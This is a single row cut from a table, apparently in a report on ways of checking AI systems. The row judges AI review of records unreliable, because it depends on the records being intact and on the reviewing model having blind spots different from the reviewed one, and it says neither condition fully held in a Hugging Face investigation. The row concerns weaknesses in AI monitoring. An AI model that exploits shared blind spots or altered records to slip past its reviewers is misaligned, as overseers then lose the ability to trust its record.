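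| AI review of records | The records are intact, and the reviewing model has different blind spots from the model under review | Unreliable; neither condition fully held in the Hugging Face investigation |
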